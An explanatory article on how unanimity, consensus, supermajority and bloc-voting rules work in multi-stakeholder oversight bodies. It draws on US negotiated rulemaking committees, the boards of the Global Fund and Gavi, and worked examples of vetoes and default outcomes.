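# Unanimity and consensus rules in multi-stakeholder oversight bodies

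## What unanimity and consensus mean in an oversight body

A multi-stakeholder oversight body is a board or committee that supervises a company, an agency or an industry and gives seats to the groups its decisions affect. Some of these bodies decide by majority vote. Others act only when all their members agree, which is called unanimity or consensus. The same vote can pass under one of these rules and fail under the other, so treating the two words as interchangeable, as people often do, causes trouble.

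### One proposal under several rules

Suppose a nine-member board oversees the care homes in a region. Three members represent the companies that run the homes, three represent residents and their families, and three represent the local authorities that pay for most of the places. The board is considering a proposal to make every home publish its staffing levels each month. Seven members vote for it. One of the residents' representatives abstains because she thinks monthly figures are too easy to falsify, and another is ill and misses the meeting. In a second version of the meeting, everything is the same except that the member who abstained votes against the proposal.

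| Decision rule | 7 for, 1 abstaining, 1 absent | 7 for, 1 against, 1 absent |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity of all nine seats | Fails | Fails |
| Unanimity of votes cast | Passes | Fails |
| Consensus (no member maintains an objection) | Passes | Fails, unless the objector gives way |
| Supermajority of seven of nine seats | Passes | Passes |
| Simple majority of votes cast | Passes | Passes |
| Bloc voting, two of the three seats in each group | Fails | Fails |

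A decision rule is the condition a body must meet to make a decision. **Unanimity** means that every voting member must agree. This definition doesn't settle how to treat abstentions and absences, so the table has two rows for unanimity. The United Nations Security Council does not call a resolution unanimous if a member abstains. In the European Union, constructive abstention lets a member state withhold its support on a matter that needs unanimity without blocking it. Absences raise the same problem. If an absence counts as a refusal, a member can block a decision by not attending. If absences are ignored, the chair can schedule the vote for a day when a critic is away. Boards deal with this by naming alternates or by setting a quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid vote).

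**Consensus** means that no member maintains an objection. A member may record their dislike of a proposal and still stand aside. Unanimity of all seats, by contrast, requires a yes from every member. An abstention therefore doesn't prevent consensus, and neither does an absence, unless the rules let absent members object in writing. However, some bodies define consensus as unanimity and others tolerate a few objections, so the term's meaning depends on each body's rules.

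A **supermajority** is a threshold above half and below all, such as seven of nine, and a **simple majority** is anything over half. Whether a proposal passes can depend on whether the rule counts seats or votes cast. Suppose one of the supporters is also absent from the second meeting, leaving six votes to one. The proposal fails if the rule requires seven of nine seats. It would pass if the rule required seven-ninths of the votes *cast*, because six of seven is 86 per cent and the threshold is about 78. Abstaining or staying away therefore has the same effect as voting no when the rule counts seats. Absent and abstaining members are left out of the total when it counts votes cast, so a simple majority could be two members against one while six abstain.

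Under **bloc voting**, the board sorts its members into groups, and a proposal needs a set majority in each. Seven votes out of nine are not enough for the care-home proposal, because only one of the three members in the residents' group voted for it. (If the board counted only votes cast within each group, the proposal would pass in the residents' group by one to nil at the first meeting and tie at the second.) Each group therefore has a veto, meaning it can block a decision alone, although no individual member can.

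### Whose seats, and what power

An oversight body is multi-stakeholder when its members answer to different groups. A panel of accountants does not qualify just because its members disagree. The U.S. Department of Education's *2026 Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization (AIM) Committee* (2026), the membership list of a panel on college accreditation, lists one seat for students and student-loan borrowers and another for veterans and serving military personnel. Each seat has a primary negotiator and an alternate, and a non-voting facilitator sits with them. Such members are there to secure their group's support. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *ACCESS Committee Ground Rules*, written for a 2016 committee on disabled air passengers, require members to represent their group's concerns so that, as far as practicable, the group can accept whatever the committee agrees. A member's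 agreement counts for much less if they cannot get their organisation to accept the decision.

Oversight bodies also differ in what their decisions do:

- A body that **advises** makes a recommendation, and someone else remains free to ignore it.
- A body that **sets rules** writes standards that others must follow.
- A body that **approves** holds a gate: the care home cannot open, or the product cannot go on sale, until the members agree.
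- A body that can **order a stop** faces an activity already under way, which continues until the members agree to halt it.

Under a unanimity rule, one dissenter can keep a safe product off the market if the body approves products, or keep a dangerous product on the market if the body orders sales to stop. The default, which is what happens when members fail to agree, therefore matters as much as the voting threshold.

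### Negotiated rulemaking, step by step

Federal agencies in the United States usually draft a regulation themselves, publish the draft for public comment and then issue a final rule. In negotiated rulemaking, the agency bargains with the affected groups over the text before it publishes a proposal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006), the Federal Aviation Administration was the first agency to try this, in 1983, on flight and rest times for airline pilots. Congress gave the practice a legal framework in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990.

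The head of the agency first judges whether the subject suits negotiation. Under the act, this depends on whether the rule would significantly affect only a limited number of identifiable interests, whether a balanced committee would negotiate in good faith, and whether it would probably reach consensus within a fixed period. The agency head must also consider whether the agency has the staff and money, and whether it will base its proposed rule on the committee's text as far as the law allows. The agency may engage a convener, an impartial person who talks to the affected parties and reports on whether a committee is feasible. Agencies thus choose subjects partly for how likely agreement looks, which matters when comparing success rates.

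If the prospects seem good, the agency publishes a notice that lists the interests at stake and the people it proposes to represent them. It must then allow at least 30 days for comments and for applications from anyone who thinks nobody on the list represents them adequately. The U.S. Department of Education allowed the minimum 30 days for its accreditation panel. It announced the committee in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official gazette, on 27 January and set 26 February as the last day for nominations. The act caps a committee at 25 members unless the agency head finds that it needs more. At least one member represents the agency and has the same rights as the other members, so the agency has a veto under unanimity.

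The facilitator, whom the committee must accept by consensus, chairs the talks. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS, 2017), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, the facilitator gets the members to agree on ground rules, draws out their positions, collects the relevant facts and steers them towards a draft. At the Education Department, the negotiators start from a draft that the department submits.

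One of that department's committees, AHEAD, met in December 2025 and January 2026 to write rules on federal grants for short job-training courses and on programmes whose graduates earn little. In the December session, the members held "pulse checks" for tentative agreement on each of seven topics, broke into caucuses to refine the wording, and then took one final consensus check on the whole text (U.S. Department of Education, 2025). On the last afternoon of the January session, the facilitator told the negotiators that a text revised over lunch should now be in their inboxes (transcript of the U.S. Department of Education's *Accountability in Higher Education and Access through Demand-Driven (AHEAD) Workforce Pell Committee*, 2026). A single vote on a package puts pressure on a member who objects to one part, since blocking that part means blocking the rest. The Transportation Department's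 committee on air passengers avoided this by voting separately on its three issues (in-flight entertainment, aircraft lavatories and service animals).

A committee that reaches consensus sends the agency a report containing the proposed rule. A committee that does not may still report the points it agreed on, and any member may attach an addendum. The agency then publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and issues the final version. The Education Department's committee on student loans finished on 6 November 2025, and the department published the proposed rule twelve weeks later, on 30 January 2026 (*Negotiated Rulemaking for Higher Education 2025-2026*, U.S. Department of Education).

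How much a committee's consensus binds the agency varies by agency. *Negotiated Rulemaking* (Carey, 2021), an overview for Congress, explains that the general act lets an agency propose the committee's text, part of it or something else, though a departure invites criticism and perhaps a lawsuit. The Education Department has a stronger commitment. If the committee reaches consensus, the department must put the agreed language in its proposed regulation, and if the committee fails, the department may write its own, according to *AHEAD Committee Continues Discussion on Teach-Out Proposal* (2026) from NASFAA, the association of student-aid administrators. This gives members who distrust the department a strong reason to agree.

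Even this commitment covers only the proposed rule. AHEAD reached consensus on its earnings rules in January 2026, but the U.S. Department of Education later announced a final rule with several changes from the proposed version, including a delay in penalties for some programmes that train people for tipped jobs. A negotiated rulemaking committee's role is therefore between advising and setting rules, and is closer to setting them in some departments than in others.

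### The legal definition of consensus

Congress defined consensus in the act as "unanimous concurrence among the interests represented" on the committee. It also allowed the committee to agree on a different definition, either general but not unanimous concurrence or some other specified standard. The U.S. Code requires only that the committee "agrees" to the change. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, a study of the procedure's record, read this as requiring the committee to accept the lower standard unanimously. That seems the natural reading, since the statutory definition applies until the committee adopts its own. Any single interest can therefore hold the committee to full unanimity, and an interest that expects to be in the minority has good reason to do so.

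Two gaps remain in the definition. It counts interests rather than people, and it doesn't address abstentions or absences. An interest is several parties who share a point of view or whom the rule would affect in a similar way. Committees fill these gaps themselves, in very different ways. Carey cites a 1995 committee on payments to hospices whose members defined consensus as an agreement that, considered as a whole, all of them "could live with". A committee on truck driver training accepted up to three dissenting votes, according to *‘Negotiated rulemaking’ for entry-level driver training standards begins*, a trade-press report from CCJ.

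The air-passenger committee set the limit at two negative votes on each issue. Under its unusually complete ground rules, an abstention is not a negative vote, alternates may stand in for absent members, and organisations with no stake or expertise in an issue agree to abstain on it. Such a limit resembles a supermajority rule but is weaker, because it caps opposition without requiring any particular level of support. A committee of 25 could approve a proposal by 23 votes to 2, but also by 10 to 2 with 13 abstentions. To protect itself, the U.S. Department of Transportation promised to base its proposal on the committee's terms only if its own representative had not dissented.

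AHEAD's negotiators voted with their thumbs. According to NASFAA, a thumb up or a thumb sideways (an abstention) preserved consensus and a single thumb down blocked it, so consensus meant that no one maintained an objection. Community College Daily's *Washington Watch* (2026) reported that consensus held in January 2026 even though the negotiator for legal-aid organisations that represent student borrowers abstained. CECU's *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization (AIM) Negotiated Rulemaking Session Two Recap*, a trade association's account, reported that the accreditation panel reached consensus on its final package in May even though the negotiators for students and for veterans both abstained. If the rule had required a yes from every seat, those two negotiators would have had to either endorse the package or block it.

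Abstaining can leave a party free to criticize the terms later. Under a bracketed clause in the air-passenger ground rules, a party that votes for the terms promises not to contradict them during public comment, but one that abstains makes no such promise. Still, an outsider who hears that a committee "reached consensus" on student aid would probably assume that the students' representative had agreed.

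### Why designers ask for everyone's agreement

Supporters of unanimity usually argue first that it protects minorities. Residents hold three of the nine seats on the care-home board and will lose every majority vote in which the companies and the local authorities vote together. If nothing can pass without the residents, the other members have to bargain with them. Supporters also expect the discussion to improve, because members who cannot outvote a critic have to answer her or change the text.

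After the vote, a decision that rival groups have all accepted also has a better claim to legitimacy with people who took no part in it, and groups that helped write a rule may be more willing to obey it and slower to sue. Carey describes this kind of buy-in as the main hope behind negotiated rulemaking, and the Congressional Research Service lists higher compliance and more inventive solutions among the benefits that advocates claim. However, agreement takes time, and requiring it gives leverage to a hold-out, a member who withholds agreement to win a concession. Coglianese looked for evidence that negotiated rulemaking saves time and reduces litigation, and complained that supporters had asserted its practical value more often than they had demonstrated it.

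## Deciding who gets a seat and who can block

A party can hold out only if it or its allies have seats, so the choice of members largely determines who will have leverage later. The designer has to decide which groups count as affected, who speaks for each, whether a single seat or only a bloc of seats can stop a decision, and whether the public authority is a member. If the body controls its own rules and acts only by unanimity, these choices are hard to undo, because any member who would lose from a change can veto it.

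### Which groups count as affected

Most rules affect more people than could sit on a committee. Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act, the agency head addresses this by applying seven tests of whether a subject suits negotiation. The left-hand column below lists the tests, following Carey, and the right-hand column gives an inference about what each one guards against.

| What the agency head must consider | What it guards against |
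|---|---|
| Whether there is a need for a rule | Months of bargaining over nothing |
| Whether the rule would significantly affect only a limited number of identifiable interests | A committee too large to bargain, or one that omits people who will attack the result |
| Whether a balanced committee is likely to represent those interests and negotiate in good faith | One side packing the committee, or members who attend only to obstruct |
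| Whether consensus is likely within a fixed period | Open-ended talks in which the most patient member wins |
| Whether negotiation would delay the rule | Supporters of the old rule using the talks to prolong it |
| Whether the agency has the resources and will commit them | Talks that collapse for lack of staff or money |
| Whether the agency will base its proposal on the consensus as far as the law allows | Members making concessions for a text that the agency then drops |

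The limit on the number of interests shapes membership the most. Payments to hospices affect a fairly small set of organised parties, whereas decisions by a body overseeing AI developers could affect nearly everyone.

The act's cap of 25 members serves the same purpose. ACUS had warned that negotiation does not work when too many interests are involved, and Carey gives more than 25 negotiators as the example. Under a unanimity rule, if each member independently had a 10 per cent chance of refusing a proposal, a nine-member board would agree about 39 per cent of the time and a 25-member committee about 7 per cent. These figures only illustrate the effect of size, since real members influence one another and bargaining is meant to change their minds. Agencies sometimes exceed the cap, and a federal committee on areas short of medical care had 28 members.

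Congress sometimes settles the membership itself. For regulations on Native American housing, it required a committee made up only of representatives of the federal government and of geographically diverse small, medium and large tribes. This lets the agency avoid an argument about who is affected, but it excludes anyone else with a stake, such as lenders.

### Who speaks for each group

Two international health funds have unusually detailed rules on who gets a seat. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria pays for treatment and prevention, and Gavi pays for vaccines in poor countries. Neither is strictly an oversight body, but both reserve seats for governments, companies and civil society, and let each constituency (the group behind a seat) choose its own representative. Under Gavi's *Board and Board Committee Operating Procedures* (2020), the governance committee may object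 to a constituency's choice only if the person lacks the minimum qualifications or the constituency broke its own selection procedure. The constituency can replace its representative at any time.

One board member often has to represent competing interests. The working procedures of DCVMN (2014), a network of vaccine makers in developing countries, give its Gavi seat to the chief executive or a senior vice-president of one member company. The seat rotated every three years at that time. At the Global Fund, two constituencies represent 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the African Constituency Bureau's *Africa's Voice at the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting*. Members like these have to agree on a position with the companies or countries they represent before they can negotiate with the rest of the board.

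This leads to a problem that no bylaw fully solves. Suppose the residents' groups on the care-home board instruct their representative to accept nothing less than monthly staffing figures, and the companies offer quarterly figures plus unannounced inspections. She may think the offer is better for residents, but she has to refuse it or ask for an adjournment. If she is free to decide and accepts, the families may disown her, and the companies will have made a concession for an agreement that doesn't hold. American negotiators face this risk openly. Carey notes that groups on a committee may later oppose the rule they helped write. Unanimity makes both outcomes worse, because one member's rigid instructions can block everyone, and if her constituency rejects a deal she accepted, the decision lacks the unanimous support it appears to have.

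The two funds compromise in different ways. The bylaws of the Global Fund (2022) treat members as representatives first, and require them to act in good faith in the Fund's best interests "subject to" that role. The statutes of Gavi (2018) excuse members from any decision that conflicts with the rules or principles of the organisation that sent them, and board decisions do not bind those organisations. Sensibly, a representative who becomes Gavi's vice chair stops voting and speaking for the constituency, and an alternate does both instead. Gavi's procedures also call for background papers ten business days before a meeting, which gives members some time to consult the people they represent.

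Critics think this arrangement encourages the wrong loyalty. *My Board Has More Stakeholders Than Yours!* (2012), a Center for Global Development blog post by someone who had served on and helped create boards, argues that members too often act for competing interests when they should act as directors, whose first allegiance is to the organisation and its mandate. The post also describes how CGIAR, an agricultural research partnership that donors alone had governed, brought in NGOs and private companies. It says the new arrangement collapsed in 2002 because the partners could not reconcile research needs, poverty reduction and commercial interests. One practitioner's experience and one briefly told case show that the problem occurs, but not how often.

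The same post accepts that voice and diverse perspectives matter, and does not call for restricting membership. *Options for Reforming the Global Fund Board*, a 2014 paper by the Global Fund watchdog Aidspan, called the board's routine work consistently inadequate but described its full votes for NGOs as innovative and admired. People who run clinics or live with a disease know things that donors do not, and a vote makes them harder to ignore.

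The argument for directors also seems weaker for an oversight body than for a fund. Members of a fund share a mission, at least in principle, but residents sit on a care-home board because their interests differ from those of the companies it supervises. Asking them to put the board's mandate first helps only if everyone agrees what the mandate requires. A designer can still dilute constituency loyalties by adding members who represent no constituency. Gavi's *By-Laws of October 29, 2008* (2020) provided for 18 representatives and 9 unaffiliated members chosen for their skills.

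### Vetoes for seats and vetoes for blocs

The Global Fund's board has 20 voting members in two groups of ten. The first group has eight donors, one private company representative and one private foundation. The second has seven developing-country representatives, two NGOs and a representative of people living with the diseases the fund targets. The board must first try for consensus. If that fails, any voting member can call a vote, and a motion needs two-thirds of the members present in each group. When all 20 members attend, a motion needs seven votes in each group, so four members of either group can block it.

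Compare this with two other rules for the same 20 seats:

| | Every seat has a veto | Two-thirds of all 20 | Two-thirds of each ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest members who can block | 1 | 7 | 4 from the same group |
| 19 for, 1 against | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 16 for, 4 against, all in one group | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 14 for, 6 against, three in each group | Fails | Passes | Passes |

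Under the bloc rule, a motion with 16 supporters can fail while one with 14 passes, because the location of the opposition matters as well as its size. That protects donors from implementers and vice versa. If each member again has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, all 20 agree 12 per cent of the time, while both groups reach seven votes 97 per cent of the time. (Members of a group often object together, which is the reason for having groups, so the real gap should be smaller.)

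Some members lose power when a board moves from seats to blocs. Seven developing-country members can outvote the two NGOs and the representative of affected communities in their bloc. Those three can block a decision only if a government joins them or two governments stay away. The eight donors can likewise outvote the company and the foundation. The designer therefore has to consider who shares a bloc with whom, because a patients' group placed with governments has much less power than it would have in a bloc of its own.

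Attendance also affects how many members it takes to block a motion. The Global Fund's quorum is a majority of each group, and if only six members of a group attend, three can block. Abstaining has the same effect as voting no, because the rule counts members present. When the board decides without a vote, a motion passes unless four members of either group object. The exception is a motion to refuse funding, which passes unless four members of each group object, so blocking a refusal takes at least eight people.

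Gavi's board, which has no voting blocs, also seeks consensus first, but then decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 27 vote, 18 can pass a motion and ten can block it. Neither the five donor governments, the five developing-country governments nor the nine unaffiliated members can block alone. A single member can veto a decision only in particular situations. A decision outside a meeting needs written approval from every voting member within the set period, so a member can block it by refusing or by not replying. For annual accounts, minutes and most appointments, the board can instead circulate a motion that passes unless a member objects.

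Voting by bloc can be combined with other thresholds. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, reserves some decisions for its members' meeting. Its articles (2023) require two-thirds of all members plus a majority of both the independent and the investor members for most of these decisions, and unanimity for one. Blocs also make voting rules more complex. GCERF, a fund for community work against violent extremism, had planned to require a majority in each of two groups, but its secretariat proposed a simple majority instead "for the sake of simplicity" (*Governance Documents Part 1*, 2015).

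A veto can also be limited by subject. *When Should Control Be Shared?* (Meyersson Milgrom, Milgrom and Singh, 2022) examines why companies rarely give lenders and workers board votes but often give them vetoes by contract. A lender may have to approve asset sales, for example, and a union may have to approve new technology. The paper argues that a contract can confine the veto to decisions where interests clash sharply, while a supermajority rule on a mixed board can deadlock decisions that don't need a veto. By this reasoning, residents could hold a veto over staffing standards and an ordinary vote on the board's budget.

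Their model also shows that a poorly informed stakeholder with a veto may block good projects. A manager proposes a project that may create value but also shifts some money from a stakeholder to the manager. The manager knows how much, but the stakeholder may not. A stakeholder with a veto never lets a harmful project through. However, an uninformed stakeholder will approve every good project only if the average possible shift exceeds the smallest possible one by no more than the project's total gain. Suppose a reorganisation of care homes would create £10 million of value and shift between nothing and £30 million from residents to companies, with every amount equally likely. The average shift is £15 million, which is more than the £10 million gain, so residents who cannot see the accounts will block some worthwhile plans. If the maximum were £16 million, the average would be £8 million and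 they would approve them all. The model has only two parties and lets them compensate each other, which public bodies often cannot do, so vetoes there may block even more. The result is still a good reason to give anyone with a veto access to the accounts.

### Whether the public authority is a member

In 1985, ACUS recommended that the agency have a seat on American negotiating committees. One benefit is that the other members learn what the agency will accept before they make concessions. The objection is that the agency gives up too much in exchange. Carey cites one critic who called negotiated rulemaking "a corporatist abdication of public authority to private interests". That criticism is less fair if the agency can write its own rule when talks fail, because the other members then have some influence over the rule but can't block it. Without that power, every regulated company with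 a seat has a veto over public policy.

An authority can also attend without a vote. The World Health Organization has a non-voting seat at the Global Fund and a voting one at Gavi. Voting becomes awkward when the authority has money at stake. According to the Center for Global Development, the World Bank's lawyers advised it not to take Gavi funds if it wanted to stay on the board, and the bank kept its seat and gave up the money. Suppliers have the same difficulty. In 2012 vaccine manufacturers left Gavi's executive committee but stayed on the full board. Gavi's chair said this would simplify decisions, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *GAVI "strengthens governance structure"* (2012).

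### Groups without an organisation, and demands for more seats

Groups can choose their own representatives only if they can organise a choice, which care-home residents with dementia and future residents cannot do. The Negotiated Rulemaking Act lets overlooked parties apply for a seat and lets agencies pay some members' expenses, but neither provision helps people who have never heard of the committee. Under Gavi's harsher rules, a constituency that fails to name a candidate for more than a year loses its seat unless the board grants a waiver.

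The Global Fund comes closest to an answer with its board seat for affected communities. The holder must belong to an NGO and either be living with HIV/AIDS or come from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria. This brings direct experience to the board but still relies on NGOs to find the person. Where no such organisation exists, the oversight body's designer could appoint a charity or a public advocate to represent the group. The group couldn't dismiss a bad appointee, which is a reason to be cautious about giving that seat its own veto.

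When each seat carries a veto, groups without a seat will press for one, because any member can block them and they can block nobody. A group that already has a seat gains no extra blocking power from a second, but factions within it may want separate seats so that each can block alone. Under majority or bloc voting, every group has reason to want extra seats. Both funds face steady pressure over representation even without seat vetoes. Gavi's *GC Chair Report* (2026) records a request for stronger board representation from the countries that receive its support. Gavi's donors allot their five seats by money committed, and the United States lost its seat after making no pledge, according to *Scoop*, a report from the development news site Devex.

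The Global Fund found an easier way to admit newcomers. Public donors that have each pledged at least $10 million but are outside the voting constituencies share one non-voting seat. Meanwhile, Aidspan reported, the existing donors were working out how to spread smaller donors across the voting seats without crowding too many into a few. Adding members is also easier when blocs hold the veto. If the care-home board adds a fourth residents' seat, a bloc rule still leaves three groups able to block, while unanimity lets all ten members do so.

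## Settling what happens when members do not agree

A veto helps a member only if she prefers the outcome of a failed vote to the proposal. Members under a unanimity rule therefore have equal formal power but can have very unequal bargaining power, and who has the advantage depends on what that outcome is.

### How the default changes the result

Suppose a five-member board has to decide how strict a safety rule should be, on a scale from 0 (no requirements) to 10. The members' preferred levels, or ideal points, are 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9. Each member prefers options closer to her ideal point. The board has nothing else to decide, so members can't trade votes.

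In this example, a weak rule, at 2 on a scale of strictness, stays in force if the five-member board can't agree on a replacement. All five members want a stricter rule, but one member's ideal is 3. She rejects anything above 4, because it would be further from her ideal than the current rule is. Unanimity therefore yields at most 4, even though the other four members would all prefer 5.

Open majority voting, in which any member can propose an alternative, leads to 6 instead. The members at 6, 8 and 9 vote down any looser rule, and the members at 3, 5 and 6 vote down any stricter one.

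If the default is instead 9, perhaps because a strict temporary rule is in force, the member at 9 has what she wants and blocks every change. The result stays at 9, although the other four would all prefer 8. Majority voting still leads to 6.

The table adds some other defaults, assuming that a member who is indifferent agrees.

| Default | What all five would accept instead | Result under unanimity | Result under open majority voting |
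|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything up to 6 | Between 3 and 6 | 6 |
| 2 | Anything up to 4 | Between 3 and 4 | 6 |
| Anywhere from 3 to 9 | Nothing | The default stays | 6 |
| 10 | Anything down to 8 | Between 8 and 9 | 6 |

Any default from 3 to 9 stays in place, because a stricter rule is worse for the member at 3 and a looser one is worse for the member at 9. Unanimity here protects only a minority that likes the default, although its supporters say it protects minorities in general. If the default is 2, the member at 9 is also in a minority and has a veto, but she can use it only to keep the rule she likes least.

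A very bad default can make agreement easier. When failure means no rule at all, the member at 3 will accept anything up to 6. But attaching such a default to every negotiation is risky, because talks sometimes fail anyway and the public then has to live with the default.

Real boards usually decide several matters at once, so members can make trades that this example leaves out. The member at 3 might accept a 6 in return for something she cares about more. Real members may also have to guess what the default will be.

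### Permission and prohibition

The outcome when members disagree often depends on how the body frames the question. Under **unanimity to permit**, an action needs every member's agreement, so one objector can block it. If the nine-member care-home board must agree unanimously before a new home opens, one residents' representative can keep it shut. Under **unanimity to prohibit**, an action goes ahead unless every member agrees to stop it. One company representative could then keep a home running even if the rest of the board voted to close it.

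Requiring unanimity to permit a home and requiring it to prohibit one lead to opposite mistakes. Suppose each member independently has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a home. Under unanimity to permit, the board would turn away 61 per cent of good homes, because one mistaken objector is enough. Under unanimity to prohibit, it would leave 61 per cent of dangerous homes open. Members who see the same evidence and argue about it should do better than this, but the direction of the error would be the same. The designer has to decide which mistake does more harm and which the board can more easily reverse. A wrongly refused home can apply again, though families may be waiting for its places. The harm to residents of a dangerous home may be permanent.

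It's easy to switch between these rules without noticing. If a home's licence lasts until the board revokes it, the board needs unanimity to prohibit. If the licence expires every year unless the board renews it, the board needs unanimity to permit. Adding an expiry date therefore moves the advantage from the company's allies to its critics, even though the voting threshold hasn't changed. (A vote to release an AI model and a vote to withdraw one differ in the same way.)

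### When the agency writes the rule instead

When members do not agree, the decision can also pass to someone else. The Education Department's student-aid committees of 2025 and 2026 worked this way. The U.S. Department of Education's *Accountability in Higher Education and Access through Demand-driven Workforce Pell Committee Protocols* (2025) sets out the terms for AHEAD, the committee on job-training grants and graduates' earnings. A single dissent blocked consensus, and the department could then write its own rule, keeping as much or as little of the discussion as it liked.

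The department committed to propose any agreed text, but it could still depart from the text if it reopened the talks or sent the negotiators a written explanation. In return, members promised that they, their employers and their sponsoring organisations would not comment negatively on a proposal that used the agreed language. Unlike the air-passenger committee's ground rules, the protocols made no exception for members who abstained.

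The table follows the U.S. Department of Education's calendar and the records of the votes. The last row relies on CECU's account.

| Committee | Subject | Final consensus check |
|---|---|---|
| PSLF, June–July 2025 | Which employers qualify for Public Service Loan Forgiveness | No consensus: one against, one abstaining |
| RISE, September–November 2025 | Student loan limits and repayment | Consensus, one abstaining |
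| AHEAD, December 2025 | Grants for short job-training courses | Consensus |
| AHEAD, January 2026 | Programmes whose graduates earn little | Consensus, one abstaining |
| AIM, April–May 2026 | College accreditation | Consensus, two abstaining |

In the five-member example, this arrangement would be like letting the member at 9 write the rule whenever talks fail. She would seem to have no reason to accept anything but 9. The department made concessions anyway, which suggests that it gained something from consensus, perhaps a promise that the main interest groups would not make hostile comments. If consensus were worth slightly more than one point of strictness to the member at 9, she would accept 8. So would everyone else, including the member at 3, who would rather be five points from her ideal than six. The member at 3 would be voting sincerely, but her vote would show almost nothing about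 whether she thinks 8 is a good rule.

### One objection and its consequences

Public Service Loan Forgiveness (PSLF) cancels the remaining federal student debt of people who make 120 qualifying monthly payments while working for a government or an eligible non-profit. In March 2025, President Trump ordered the U.S. Department of Education to exclude employers whose activities have a "substantial illegal purpose". The committee considering this change met for three days. According to the department, officials made 15 substantive changes to the text in response to members' suggestions. By the last afternoon, the draft required the Secretary of Education to prove an illegal purpose by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard. Under the draft, employers also could not lose eligibility for exercising their constitutional rights.

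Betsy Mayotte, who held the single seat for civil rights organisations, consumer advocates and legal-aid groups (U.S. Department of Education, *2025 Negotiated Rulemaking Public Service Loan Forgiveness*, 2025), still objected. She feared that the department would use the rule against "sanctuary" cities, states and universities, a loose term for places that limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The session transcript, *Negotiated Rulemaking Session 1, Day 3, Afternoon* (U.S. Department of Education, 2025), records her asking for language to rule this out, even if only in the preamble, the explanatory text that doesn't bind the agency. Officials replied that "sanctuary" had no settled definition and that they couldn't promise to spare some employers and not others. Mayotte answered that she wanted to exclude a scenario, not a type of employer, but the department didn't change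 its position.

In an informal check on that part of the text, Mayotte held her thumb sideways. The facilitator then called for consensus on the whole package and reminded members that, if they did not reach it, the department "may write what it wishes". Mayotte turned her thumb down. The negotiator for lenders and guarantors in an older loan programme abstained. He had explained earlier that PSLF wasn't available to his constituency and that he would leave the policy to others.

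Mayotte's veto stopped the committee's text but not the regulation. The department published its own proposal on 18 August and a final rule on 31 October, just under four months after she objected. According to NAICU's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from an association of private non-profit colleges, the proposal lowered the standard of proof to a preponderance of the evidence. Under that standard, the department need only find that a violation is more likely than not. The proposal therefore dropped a protection that the committee's last draft had contained, though this one change doesn't show that the whole text got worse.

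Even so, blocking may have been a reasonable choice. Czulada (2025), who attended for an advocacy group that opposed the rule, called the talks "lose-lose" for borrowers. She believed that the proposal was illegal and that agreeing to it would have helped the department break the law. A member who believes this may prefer fighting a harsher rule from outside to endorsing a milder one. Czulada also wrote that officials told members "this deal goes away if you don't come to consensus", and that many gave in although their questions suggested they disagreed.

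The department gave a very different account in its press release, announcing that "an overwhelming majority of the committee" had voted to refine the definitions and that only one negotiator opposed the proposal. But the facilitator had told members just before the check that consensus was not a vote and that the majority didn't rule. Walter noted in *Final Day of Neg Reg Concludes Without Consensus on Proposed PSLF Rules*, a NASFAA report, that many negotiators had raised concerns during the talks. The department's majority in favour included any members who had raised a thumb only to avoid something worse.

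### Warnings before the vote

RISE, the student-loan committee, had to settle 17 provisions under a law Congress passed in 2025. Members argued most about who counts as a professional student, because such students can borrow more. On 6 November 2025, before an informal check on the definition, Under Secretary of Education Nicholas Kent listed the concessions the department had made, such as adjusting repayments for married couples who both have loans. The U.S. Department of Education's transcript, *Reimagining and Improving Student Education (RISE) Session 2, Day 4, Afternoon* (2025), records his warning that if members failed to agree on any one provision, the department could reconsider every concession and might return to the ten professional programmes it had started the week with. "It puts everything at jeopardy," he said, adding that he wasn't trying to bully anyone into voting.

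Four negotiators put their thumbs up and five held them sideways. In *Consensus Reached*, another NASFAA report, Carrasco interpreted the sideways thumbs as hesitation. She also pointed out that the department could write a new definition without the negotiators, so they might end up with something worse than its opening offer.

Later that afternoon, the department gave members an hour to read the full text and then held a single vote on all 17 provisions, a day earlier than planned. Several negotiators had already said that they couldn't stay for the last day. The department's negotiator called the package "an all or nothing", then said she shouldn't have put it like that. Everyone supported it except the negotiator for veterans and military borrowers, who abstained. He gave no reason when he voted, but he had earlier asked to see text ensuring that the new rules wouldn't undercut other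 programmes for service members. Officials had told him that it would appear only in documents they hadn't written yet, and he complained that they were asking him to bet.

Members improved the text before the RISE vote, so it would be unfair to treat the vote as mere submission. One negotiator proposed a minimum payment of $50 a month on a new fixed repayment plan. He argued that this would let a borrower who owed $1,000 at 6 per cent interest repay the loan within about two years, instead of taking almost ten and paying hundreds of dollars in interest. Nobody objected, and the department accepted the change immediately. It also agreed to count certain lump-sum payments towards loan forgiveness, and when the legal-aid side found a flaw in the wording, it promised to correct it. NAICU considered many of the provisions uncontroversial and thought several of the concessions would benefit students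 and colleges.

Congress had also settled some questions in advance. When members objected that months of paused repayments would no longer count towards forgiveness under the new plan, officials replied that the law required this. If they were right, blocking consensus would not have made those months count. Agreement on such a provision is therefore weak evidence that members liked it.

The U.S. Department of Education's transcript shows that AHEAD's members gave quite different reasons for their votes on the earnings rules in January 2026. Twelve of the thirteen voters supported the text. The taxpayers' negotiator was "thrilled". The negotiator for private non-profit colleges called it a good compromise, but stressed that the committee was voting on how to carry out Congress's decision, not on the decision itself. The negotiator for state workforce agencies called it a good but imperfect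 compromise, and said that accountability was too important to risk having no clear standard.

The legal-aid negotiator said she abstained because the talks had made it clear to her that students in certificate programmes would lose their protections altogether if she blocked consensus. She said those students were "just too important for me to take that risk".

### Consent or fear of the default

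The legal-aid negotiator plainly acted out of fear of the default. She had some reason to believe the warning, since the department had lowered the standard of proof after the PSLF talks failed. The other votes are harder to interpret. A thumb up shows only that a member thought the text was at least as good as the rule she expected the department to write alone. Some members clearly liked what they had negotiated. Others may have shared the legal-aid negotiator's fear but not said so, since they were voting in public, in front of the officials who would write the alternative.

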